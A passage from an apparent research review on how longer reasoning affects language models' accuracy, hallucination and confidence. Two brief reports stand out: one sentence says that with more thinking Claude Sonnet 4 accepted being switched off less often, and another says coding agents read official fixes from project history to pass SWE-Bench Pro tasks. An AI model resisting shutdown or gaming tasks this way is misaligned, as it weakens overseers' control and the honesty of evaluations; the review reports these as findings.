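The bound limits accuracy to the same level however long the reasoning trace is, and a model may score well below it. Zhao and colleagues do not measure I(A; M) for any real question, so the theorem can't show whether accuracy stayed flat in their tests because the models lacked the facts or because they had the facts but could not recall them by thinking longer. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that thinking does recover some stored facts.

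The theorem also does not predict that a model will answer more questions after thinking longer. Fano's bound counts a declined question as an error, so P does not distinguish wrong answers from refusals. A model with no information could think for an hour and still avoid wrong answers by declining every question.

What the theory does provide is a link between the two. Wrong answers are the questions answered minus those answered correctly, and the share answered correctly can't exceed the ceiling:

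wrong-answer rate ≥ answer rate − (I(A; M) + ln 2) / ln m

With unknown birthdays the last term is about 12%, so a model that answers 20% of the questions must get at least 8% of all the questions wrong, and one that answers 80% must get at least 68% wrong. The answer rate is an input to the formula, which does not explain why the rate changes. Zhao and colleagues found that this rate rose in most of the models whose errors increased, and they leave the cause to future research. One possible cause is scoring that rewards guessing.

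### Missing information and missing computation

Mutual information doesn't account for how hard the information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an intercepted message in code. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so the information is already there in the ordinary sense, but an eavesdropper with an ordinary computer can't use it. Decryption creates information under the measure of usable information that the paper proposes, but no amount of computation can help an eavesdropper who never intercepted the message.

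Kalai and colleagues report a simple error caused by too little computation. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and got 1. The question contained all the information needed, but counting the letters was difficult because the model reads tokens such as "EEP" instead of single letters.

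Many factual questions require both stored facts and reasoning. One FRAMES question asks who would have been British prime minister when Princess Diana was ten, had she been born three years earlier. With a budget of 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro only got as far as her new birth year and answered Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, it used dates it already had stored to work out that she would have turned ten in 1968, and correctly answered Harold Wilson. Of the FRAMES questions that Gemini stopped getting wrong with the larger budget, it answered 71.5% correctly. By contrast, Grok-3 mini declined to answer nearly all of the SimpleQA questions it stopped getting wrong.

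Zhao and colleagues also compared no thinking, or almost none, with a small amount. These are SimpleQA results, with the declined share worked out from the other two:

| Model | Thinking tokens | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 20.1% | 24.5% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5 | 477 | 41.4% | 14.9% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 12.6% | 29.1% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 22.4% | 48.1% | 29.5% |
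| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 3.8% | 77.1% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 618 | 3.3% | 30.0% | 66.7% |

GPT-5 doubled its accuracy with fewer than 500 tokens of thinking, so it must have had many of these facts stored without being able to produce them immediately. The next several thousand tokens barely changed its accuracy. Qwen3-8B gained no right answers, which suggests that it never had the facts. Thinking still cut its wrong answers by 47 points, entirely because it declined to answer more often. The flat accuracy curves in the main experiment therefore show the effect of additional thinking by models that are already thinking.

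### The same questions with and without search

The theorem applies only to systems that have no outside source. To see what changes when a system has one, Zhao and colleagues used *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a test that pairs 830 obscure questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents that includes the evidence for each answer. In a typical question, the system has to name an animated film from the 1980s, and the only other clue is that someone who shares a name with the winner of an architecture medal wrote an article about the film's allegory.

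On 200 of these questions, GPT-5 mini with a search tool improved on both counts as it thought longer:

| GPT-5 mini with search | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least thinking | 41.2% | 16.6% | 42.2% |
| Most thinking | 53.0% | 8.0% | 39.0% |

Its accuracy among answered questions rose from 71% to 87%. Without search, accuracy did not change with nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, and wrong answers rose by more than 10 points.

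Zhao and colleagues describe the condition with search as limited by computation. That is only partly right, because a model that thinks longer with a search tool usually also searches more. Chen and colleagues measured this on gpt-oss-20b:

| Effort, gpt-oss-20b with search | Searches per question | Evidence documents found | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.9 | 17.4% | 13.4% |
| Medium | 13.6 | 41.3% | 29.9% |
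| High | 23.9 | 49.3% | 34.6% |

Accuracy rose a little more slowly than the share of evidence the model found, so most of the gain seems to come from the extra documents and not from harder thinking about the same ones. Results for GPT-4.1, a model without reasoning training, support this, because its main obstacle was finding the information. It answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when it was given all the relevant documents at the start. When it had to search for itself, it answered 35.4% correctly with the better of two search engines and 14.6% with the other.

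Sometimes the missing information is in neither the model nor a library. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tests models on psychiatric case descriptions, some of which leave out details needed for a diagnosis. With thinking switched off, Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed too early in 24.2% of the incomplete cases. A thinking budget of 128 tokens lowered this to 18.9%, but with 2,048 tokens the rate was 23.2%. The model also withheld a diagnosis in about 71% of the cases that did contain enough information, so it was poor at distinguishing complete cases from incomplete ones, with or without a long reasoning trace.

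### Questions about things that do not exist

A question about an invented term has no true answer that a model could have stored. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up 62,411 names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Delta Air train crash", by recombining parts of real ones, and threw out any that occurred in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They asked models whether each thing exists, what it means, and when and where it arose. Any response that treats the thing as real counts as an invention.

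They conclude that reasoning models make up answers more often than other models. When asked for a place connected with an invented term, gpt-oss-20b at low effort made up a place in 73% of cases and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model in 59%. Five of the six smaller general-purpose models did so in 3% to 44% of cases, but the sixth, Gemma 3 12B, did so in 85%. Since these models come from different developers, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) offers more direct evidence. Across 20 sets of questions, many of them unanswerable, training a model to reason made it 24% worse at abstaining on average.

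A larger budget did not have that effect in Jung and Gonen's test. They compared low and medium effort on gpt-oss-20b, one of the models whose wrong answers had risen so sharply on SimpleQA, and the rate of invention fell on every type of question. These are the results for invented terms:

| Question | Invented, low effort | Invented, medium effort | Medium-effort responses finished |
|---|---|---|---|
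| Does it exist? | 4% | 2% | 98% |
| What does it mean? | 55% | 41% | 80% |
| When did it arise? | 55% | 31% | 51% |
| Where did it arise? | 73% | 44% | 25% |

The last column weakens the finding considerably, because at medium effort the model often ran out of tokens before answering, and the rates include only finished responses. For the question about place, three quarters of the responses were unfinished, so the true rate could be anywhere from 11% to 86%. If every unfinished response had been an invention, medium effort would still have a lower rate only for the question about meaning, at 53% against 55%. In the same test on invented events and other named things, it would not have a lower rate for any of the four questions under that assumption. At high effort so few responses finished that Jung and Gonen do not report a rate.

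The finding may still be right. Jung and Gonen suggest that extra tokens help a model recall stored information, but this explanation is hard to apply when there is nothing to recall. The first row of the table points to another explanation. When asked directly, gpt-oss-20b almost always recognized that it did not know the term, but it still supplied a meaning or a date when the question assumed the term was real. The model already had the information it needed to decline, and a longer trace gives it more chances to check. On SimpleQA, the person and the award are both real, so checking whether they exist gives the model no reason to decline.

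## Where more thinking recovers right answers and where it loses them

Thinking raises accuracy most when a question contains everything the model needs to work out the answer. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight recent models on the same tasks at each reasoning-effort setting. At each setting, every model attempted the 30 problems of AIME 2026 ten times, the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond four times, and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, which involve typing commands on a computer, once.

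| Accuracy by effort setting | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, GPT-5.6-sol | 55.3% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| AIME, GPT-5.6-luna | 25.3% | 75.7% | 85.3% | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| AIME, Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.7% | 72.3% | 86.3% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| GPQA, GPT-5.6-sol | 82.4% | 91.0% | 90.7% | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| GPQA, GPT-5.6-luna | 64.0% | 81.8% | 84.8% | 88.9% | 90.0% |
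| Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol | 66.3% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-luna | 39.3% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% |

GPT-5.6-luna's error rate on GPQA fell from 36% without thinking to 10% at the highest setting. Much of the gain comes from turning thinking on. GPT-5.6-sol gained 44 points on AIME, 41 of them between no thinking and low effort. Claude Sonnet 5, however, did worse at low effort than with thinking off, perhaps because a model with thinking off can still write out its working in the visible answer.

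Larger token budgets often add little because models leave most of the tokens unused. *ReasonLab* (2026) reports that raising the budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens on multiple-choice questions added between 0.5 and 2.1 points for four models. On average, the models used only 7% to 20% of the larger budget.

Gains on coding tasks can come from agents reading the official fix. On 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which asks an agent to repair real software projects, GPT-5.6-sol rose from 61.4% at low effort to 77.3% at the highest. But the projects' stored history could contain the official fix, and the agent read it on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at the highest. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model scored 59.1% at both settings. More effort still helped some models under these restrictions, with Kimi K3 gaining 16 points and DeepSeek V4 Flash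 18 between low and maximum effort.

Thinking also helps little when a model has misread its input. GPT-5.5 scored 2.4% without thinking and 10.6% at the highest thinking setting on *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a test with 85 questions about images. The highest setting cost nearly a hundred times as much.

### Facts a model has stored but cannot produce

Thinking can also help a model produce a fact that it has stored but otherwise fails to recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion in Israel measured how common such facts are. They asked 13 models ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, sampling eight answers per question.

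A fact counted as encoded if the model could reproduce it when given the passage it came from. One prompt gave the model the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and asked it to continue. The other replaced the last sentence of the passage with a direct question. More than half of the gradable answers to at least one of the two prompts had to be right. Thinking was off for both, because a model that thinks might infer the answer instead of remembering it.

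A fact counted as known only if the model answered four questions about it correctly without the passage. Two questions followed the order of the fact in Wikipedia, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two reversed it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of the facts without thinking and 11–12% with thinking. Among models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. Under 5% of responses were partly right, unanswered or impossible to grade, so the recovered facts mostly replaced wrong answers, not refusals.

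The definitions create part of the gap between encoding and recall, because a fact has to pass only one of two tests to count as encoded but all four to count as known. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, 99% of facts would count as encoded and 66% as known. The definitions can't explain the whole gap, since GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of its encoded facts on the direct questions alone. The passage may also help a model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that are easy to guess from it.

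Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most visited. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least visited pages and 84.6% from the most visited. Thinking added 20 points for the least visited pages and 11 for the most visited. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones. Models could usually pick the right answer to a reverse question from a list, which suggests that they have stored the connection but can't easily recall it in reverse.

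These gains come from switching thinking on, whereas Zhao and colleagues lengthened it. Models may also use their thinking poorly. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not do their best thinking about factual questions by default. Training can help them recall facts, and so can an instruction to think step by step, which they do not need in mathematics.

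### How thinking helps recall

A question like this has no steps to work through, so it isn't obvious why thinking should help. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman et al.) tested two explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

One explanation is that the model benefits from extra computation whatever the text contains. The researchers replaced each reasoning trace with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and then had the model answer. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set built from simple templates. Ordinary thinking scored 27.9% and 56.9%, so on single answers the filler produced most of the gain. A single "Let me think." helped less, so switching into thinking mode can't explain the whole effect. Earlier models needed special training to benefit from filler, so training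 on reasoning traces may be why newer ones can use the extra tokens.

More filler was not always better. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,048 tokens and shrank at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384.

The other explanation is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to reach. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, the model named Jitari Malla. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers extracted the facts from such traces, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with thinking off. The model again answered Birendra, but when given filler of the same length, it named the seventh king. Across both sets of questions, the extracted facts helped more than filler of similar length. They also recovered most of the benefit of thinking when the researchers counted a question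 as solved if any of up to 100 samples was right.

The facts a model recalls can be false, which may lead it to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of traces containing only true facts ended in a right answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared traces on the same question. Traces with false facts still did worse, but the gap was much smaller.

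Keeping only reasoning traces whose facts were all true would raise accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. But this check used web search, and a system that can search the web could often look up the answer directly.

### Right answers that thinking overturns

An average gain can hide many losses. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, compared the answers of five Qwen3 models to the same TriviaQA questions with thinking off and on. The first two columns of figures are shares of all questions, and the last two are accuracies that follow from the paper's counts:

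| Qwen3 model | Wrong answer became right | Right answer became wrong | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 12.3% | 5.4% | 24.7% | 31.6% |
| 4B | 12.2% | 5.8% | 39.8% | 46.1% |
| 8B | 11.7% | 7.5% | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| 14B | 10.5% | 6.8% | 59.1% | 62.8% |
| 32B | 10.2% | 6.3% | 61.2% | 65.1% |

With the 8B model, thinking corrected 11.7 wrong answers per hundred questions but made 7.5 right answers wrong, for a net gain of 4.2. The model lost about one in seven of the answers it got right without thinking. The smallest model lost more than one in five, and the largest about one in ten. Some of these changes may be chance, since a model that samples its answers can get a question right in one run and wrong in the next in the same mode.

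Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, give a formula for this trade-off. They apply it to models that revise their own answers, but it works for any change of method. If p is the initial accuracy, r the share of wrong answers that become right and d the share of right answers that become wrong, the change in accuracy is

(1 − p)r − pd

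This is positive only when p is below r/(r + d). For the 8B model, r is 0.246 and d is 0.144, so thinking helps when initial accuracy is below 63%. If the model started at 70% on easier questions, the same rates would lower its accuracy by almost three points. The rates would probably differ on those questions, but a model that is nearly always right has few mistakes to fix and many right answers to lose. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 99 of 100 programming tasks in one attempt and 98 when it critiqued and revised its work. On harder mathematics problems, the same procedure raised its score from 76.7% to 80.0%.

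Wang and colleagues found phrases such as "But wait" and "but I'm getting confused" in the traces where the model changed a right answer to a wrong one. They conclude that thinking amplifies the model's uncertainty about the fact. But the same phrases may be just as common in traces where the model corrects a mistake, so they are weak evidence about the cause.

Wang and colleagues address this by changing how the model is trained. Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning models compares each thinking response only with other thinking responses to the same question. Their method also compares it with responses written without thinking. If the direct answers are usually right and the thinking ones usually wrong, training then discourages thinking on that question.

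### Reading a scene and predicting what happens next

In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) asked models about simulated worlds in which a program can check every answer. One is a gridworld, a small map with objects, doors, fire and water. Perceptual questions are about what is visible, such as how many keys are in a room. Causal questions are about what will happen, such as which squares will be passable after a flood spreads. They also tested models on chess positions, where causal questions are about the board after one or two more moves.

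| Error rate | Opus 4.6, thinking off | Opus 4.6, thinking on | Sonnet 4.6, thinking off | Sonnet 4.6, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, perceptual | 3.7% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Gridworld, causal | 20.1% | 25.2% | 19.7% | 24.0% |
| Gridworld, all questions | 5.9% | 6.4% | 7.2% | 7.7% |
| Chess, causal | 50.0% | 48.0% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Chess, all questions | 33.3% | 24.7% | 39.7% | 19.8% |

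In the gridworld, thinking roughly halved the rate of perceptual errors but raised the rate of causal errors by four to five points. Liu and colleagues suggest that careful reading is enough to answer a perceptual question, while predicting events gives a model more chances to invent intermediate states. But thinking reduced errors on the causal chess questions, which suggests the weakness isn't general. The reduction was slight for the Claude models and much larger for GPT-5.5, whose causal errors fell from 43% to 1%.

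The loss may therefore depend on something particular to the gridworld. Some of its causal levels include notices that contradict what the model has seen, and the model might give those notices more weight when it writes a longer trace, but the researchers did not test this. The gridworld also has only nine causal levels, so a change on one or two could account for the difference.

More thinking helped again in a third setting, built from records of agents working at a command line. Sonnet 4.6 answered 79.2% of questions correctly without thinking and 86.2% at maximum effort, with gains on every type of question. Comparisons between different models in *HalluWorld* are less reliable, because the researchers allowed 16,000 tokens for thinking but only 256 for an answer without it.

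### Long traces and lengthened traces

Hard questions can lead a model both to write more and to make more mistakes, so long traces can be wrong more often even when the extra thinking helps. Many claims that thinking too long causes errors are based on this pattern. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens on easy questions and gets 90% right, and writes 8,000 tokens on hard questions and gets 40% right. If it gets only 10% of the hard questions right when limited to 1,000 tokens, the extra thinking is helping, even though its long traces are wrong more often.

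In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a test of judgment in research and engineering, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna wrote the most reasoning tokens on the group of questions they answered worst, getting 13% to 23% right. Changing the effort setting did not affect accuracy on that group differently from the others. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) reports that longer traces often go with lower accuracy across areas of mathematics, but the areas may differ in difficulty. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), concludes that accuracy rises and then falls with length, but it combines studies that controlled length with studies that only observed it.

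Comparing several reasoning traces on the same question controls for difficulty. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares traces this way for three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems. On problems that a model solved more than 25% but at most 75% of the time, accuracy was highest near the average length of its right answers. Length made little difference on problems it nearly always or almost never solved. The peak may be partly an artifact, because the researchers measured every length relative to those of the right answers, which are near their own average by definition.

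Even on a single question, a trace can be long because the model made an early mistake, ran into a contradiction and kept searching. To measure the effect of length, researchers have to set it themselves and keep the question the same. He et al. came closer to this by training Qwen3-1.7B to write shorter traces. Its accuracy improved on many of the problems it had previously solved between a quarter and half of the time, which suggests that some of its longer traces had led to wrong answers.

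### Tasks where longer thinking lowers accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to find cases where accuracy falls as thinking gets longer. They compared thinking lengths in two ways. In the first, they requested different amounts of thinking, using token limits and words such as "think harder", or the low, medium and high settings of OpenAI's models. In the second, they requested no particular length, sampled five responses to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. Only the first method controls the length, and only loosely, because the models did not use exactly the amount requested.

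The simplest task is to count two fruits, an apple and an orange, when the prompt also contains irrelevant statistics or computer code. As the requested thinking increased, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% with the statistics, and to about 80% with the code. In its reasoning traces, the model often reached the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed about level with the statistics and improved with the code.

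With five distracting statements in the prompt, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest responses to 30% on its longest. No such drop appeared when researchers requested longer thinking, so the longest responses were probably long because the model was already confused.

Other tasks produced different mistakes:

- **Familiar wording.** The researchers dressed up trivial questions as famous puzzles, for example by describing the chance of a shared birthday "in a room of n people" and asking how many rooms there are. Models tended to apply the solution to the famous puzzle. Opus 4 and R1 did worse with more thinking. Adding distractors helped o3, apparently by making the puzzle harder to recognize.
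- **Misleading clues.** Models had to predict students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73, but with more thinking Opus 4 relied less on it and more on sleep and stress. Showing the model other students with their grades largely fixed this.
- **Logic puzzles.** Models had to match people to properties from a list of clues. Accuracy fell clearly from the shortest to the longest responses, but requested thinking gave mixed results. Opus 4 improved, got worse and then recovered. The longest traces contained more second-guessing and less systematic work, which again could be a consequence of having gone wrong.

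Gema and colleagues also found that, with more thinking, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%.

These failures are not typical of ordinary tests. On GSM8K and three other sets of arithmetic problems, models stayed highly accurate with extended thinking.

### Forcing a model to continue

*Does Thinking More always Help?* reports that making models think longer, by adding "Wait" each time they tried to stop, eventually lowered their accuracy on ordinary problems. The experiments used three small models distilled from DeepSeek R1 (trained to imitate it), with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. In one case, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. The pattern was similar for all three models. The researchers used a limit to make some traces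 shorter than normal, so some of the early rise may only reflect models having room to finish their work.

They explain the rise and fall by saying that more thinking makes a model's answers more varied. In their simplified model, answers follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance s², and the reward for an answer is another bell curve with mean m and variance v. The average reward is then

exp(−(m − μ)² / 2(v + s²)) / √(2π(v + s²))

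This is largest when v + s² = (m − μ)². If the typical answer is far from the right one, more variety makes a right answer more likely, but beyond that point most of the added answers are wrong. If the typical answer is already close, more variety only makes a right answer less likely. The paper supports this with its finding that the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers became more varied as "Wait" was added. If more answers are right, the early improvement is real whatever produced it, although the paper calls it an illusion.

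This method controls length better than a request does, but it also changes the content of the trace. "Wait" suggests that the previous conclusion was wrong, so a model may abandon a right answer because of the hint. The filler tests in *Thinking to Recall* avoid that problem, and their benefit also shrank at the longest lengths, but they used factual questions and very unnatural text.

Splitting a budget of 16,000 tokens among several independent traces and taking a vote avoided much of the loss. Accuracy was up to 22% higher than with one extended trace.

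### Declines in newer models

Gema and colleagues tested models from 2025, and the tests with forced "Wait" used small distilled models. Newer models were tested on other tasks, so we can't tell from those results whether they still fail in the same ways. The newer results do include some declines at high settings, most of them small.

On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra high. The extra high setting gained five tasks and lost eight. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time. Sun and colleagues repeated runs on another set of coding tasks and found that such reversals occurred about as often as chance would predict. On AIME and GPQA, where they ran several attempts per question, the highest setting scored best or tied for best for nearly every model.

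Language tasks show a similar pattern. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested how well models choose the meaning of a word that fits a sentence. From the lowest to the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 gained 0.6 points, Grok 4.3 lost 0.2, and the much weaker GPT-5 Nano gained more than seven. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tested models on words whose reference depends on context. GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.156 without reasoning to 0.942 at the highest setting, but Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each scored lower at their top setting than at a lower one.

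The sharpest drops come from longer tasks in which an agent can commit to a bad plan. *Parthenon Law* (2026) reports that on ten legal tasks, GPT-5.5 improved from medium to high effort, then got worse at extra high. On a few legal matters, accuracy at the top settings was less than half its medium-effort level, which the paper attributes to extra reasoning reinforcing a wrong approach. That explanation is plausible, but it rests on a few failures in a set of only ten tasks.

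## How longer thinking changes a model's confidence

Thinking can change a model's stated confidence even when the accuracy of its answers stays about the same. Studies from 2025 seem to conflict on whether that confidence becomes more or less accurate. Yoon and colleagues found that models trained to reason give more accurate confidence estimates than ordinary models. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth found in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) that a larger thinking budget makes a model overconfident.

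### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with ordinary instruction-tuned models built on the same base models. Each model answered a question, assessed its answer and chose one of ten confidence labels, from "Almost no chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). Two of the six question sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, ask for short facts. Thinking changes accuracy little on these sets, so better calibration on them can't simply come from getting more answers right.

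| | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.769 |
| TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| NonambigQA, GLM-4-32B | 64.0% | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| NonambigQA, GLM-Z1-32B (reasoning) | 57.0% | 0.209 | 0.721 |

The GLM reasoning model was better calibrated although it got fewer questions right. On TriviaQA, the non-reasoning Qwen model chose one of the two highest confidence labels more than 80% of the time. Its reasoning counterpart used a wider range but rarely reported confidence below 50%.

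The paper reports that the reasoning model did better than its non-reasoning counterpart on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 combinations of model and question set. Its tables support only 32, because R1-Distill-Qwen had a slightly higher calibration error than its counterpart on one set of math questions (0.105 compared with 0.094). The tables also give identical figures for QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode on all six question sets, which is probably a copying error. Without those two reasoning models, the count is 20 of 24.

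The size of the improvement depends on how the models express their confidence. When models wrote a probability directly instead of choosing a label, R1-Distill-Qwen's calibration error on TriviaQA was 0.184, hardly better than the ordinary model's 0.195. On NonambigQA, three of the four reasoning models tested this way had a higher calibration error than their ordinary counterparts, though for two of them the difference was tiny. But AUROC was 0.05 to 0.15 higher for the reasoning model in all eight comparisons. Thinking therefore seems to help a model separate its right answers from its wrong ones more reliably than it helps the model estimate its probability of being right.

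### Alternatives and backtracking

Yoon and colleagues argue that calibration improves because reasoning models consider other answers and go back over their steps. To see when the improvement happens, they cut each reasoning trace at eleven points, from start to end, and had the model give an answer and a confidence level at each. Asked which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500, R1-Distill-Qwen correctly answered Cleisthenes at every point. Its confidence rose when it recalled a supporting detail, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it ruled him out.

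On TriviaQA and NonambigQA, the reasoning models' calibration generally improved steadily as their reasoning progressed. Most non-reasoning models showed no clear trend, and some became less well calibrated. The test compares the same questions at different points in the reasoning, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the trend. But reasoning models normally finish thinking before they answer, and interrupting them early may itself make their stated confidence less reliable.

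The researchers then removed parts of R1-Distill-Qwen's finished traces and asked it again for an answer and a confidence. GPT-4.1 did the rewriting for the two harder kinds of removal, and the researchers checked 100 examples of each. These are the results on TriviaQA:

| What the model saw | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Its whole trace | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| No passage assessing its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
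| No hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace at all | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Without the alternatives and backtracking in the reasoning trace, calibration error was as high as with no trace, although accuracy did not fall. After the hedges were deleted, the model stated a confidence of either 95% or 65% almost every time. These levels were too high on average, but they separated right answers from wrong ones very well.

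The test's design partly explains why removing alternatives had a large effect. GPT-4.1 kept only the text that supported the final answer, and one-sided text would make almost any reader more confident. The result is good evidence that the model's stated confidence depends on the content of its trace. It is weaker evidence about a model that reasons toward one answer from the start, because such a model may never write the kind of doubts that GPT-4.1 deleted.

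Ordinary models also became better calibrated when they imitated this style. Yoon and colleagues put three of R1-Distill-Qwen's traces in the prompt as examples. Calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.135 to 0.091 for Qwen2.5, from 0.118 to 0.096 for EXAONE 3.5 and from 0.150 to 0.029 for GLM-4. The comparison prompts contained no examples, so some of the improvement may come from seeing worked answers of any kind. The comparison also used a separate message to ask for confidence, which raised GLM-4's error. With everything in one message, its error without examples was 0.084 rather than 0.150.

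Adding "Wait" to make the reasoning models keep thinking did not reliably improve their calibration further. The benefit came from thinking in a particular way.

### Guessing how confident scientists are

Lacombe and colleagues used statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors label many findings as low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers hid the labels of 300 statements and asked models to guess them. To measure overconfidence, they scored the labels from 0 to 3 and compared the average guess with the average true label.

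Gemini 2.5 Flash's guesses were 6% too high on average without thinking and 21.3% too high with a thinking budget of 384 tokens. When the model guessed how an international cancer agency had classified substances and exposures, the excess rose from 15.6% without thinking to 35.6% with a budget of 320 tokens.

Accuracy on the climate statements did not follow a simple downward path:

| Thinking budget (tokens) | Labels guessed correctly |
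|---|---|
| 0 | 41.7% |
| 64–192 (best result) | 45.0% |
| 768 | 35.7% |
| 24,576 | 41.7% |

The test has 300 statements, so the early gain amounts to only ten more correct guesses, and the lowest score to 18 fewer than without thinking. The paper concludes that overconfidence worsens as thinking budgets grow, but the increases it quotes occur within the first few hundred tokens. It also varied the budget for only one model.

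These findings are compatible with those of Yoon and colleagues because the two papers measure different things. Suppose the scientists gave a statement low confidence, and a model guesses "high" but assigns that guess only a 30% chance of being right. If guesses like this are right 30% of the time, the model is perfectly calibrated about its own answers. By Lacombe and colleagues' measure it is still overconfident, because it overrated the evidence for the statement. They did not ask how sure the model was of its guess, so a model could become better calibrated about its own answers while becoming more overconfident about the statements it rates.

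The two results may have a common cause. A model that assesses a scientific claim may mainly write down reasons to believe it, and the test with pruned traces suggests that one-sided text raises confidence. The trace Zhao and colleagues describe, in which gpt-oss-20b moved from "maybe" to "fairly sure" about a wrong date, fits this pattern. A trace that seriously considers other answers should lower confidence. Testing this explanation would require an experiment that controls both what the model writes and how much it writes.

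Longer thinking can reduce overconfidence on some tasks. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) tested questions with several right answers, where a model can be too sure that it has found them all. As the tasks got harder, models writing short traces found fewer of the answers but stayed just as confident, while models writing long traces became less confident. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) argues that longer thinking can cause overconfidence, but it used only 47 questions, and calibration error fell at the largest thinking budgets. Its reported calibration errors are also smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is mathematically impossible.

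Lacombe and colleagues got a much larger improvement from web search, which raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. They attribute this to better access to evidence. But the IPCC prints each confidence label in brackets right after the statement, so a search that finds the original sentence also finds the answer. A small model they trained on thousands of labeled statements reached only 53.7%, which makes it more likely that some of the gain came from looking up labels. Blocking the IPCC's own text during the search would show how much of the gain came from this.

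### A reward for honest confidence

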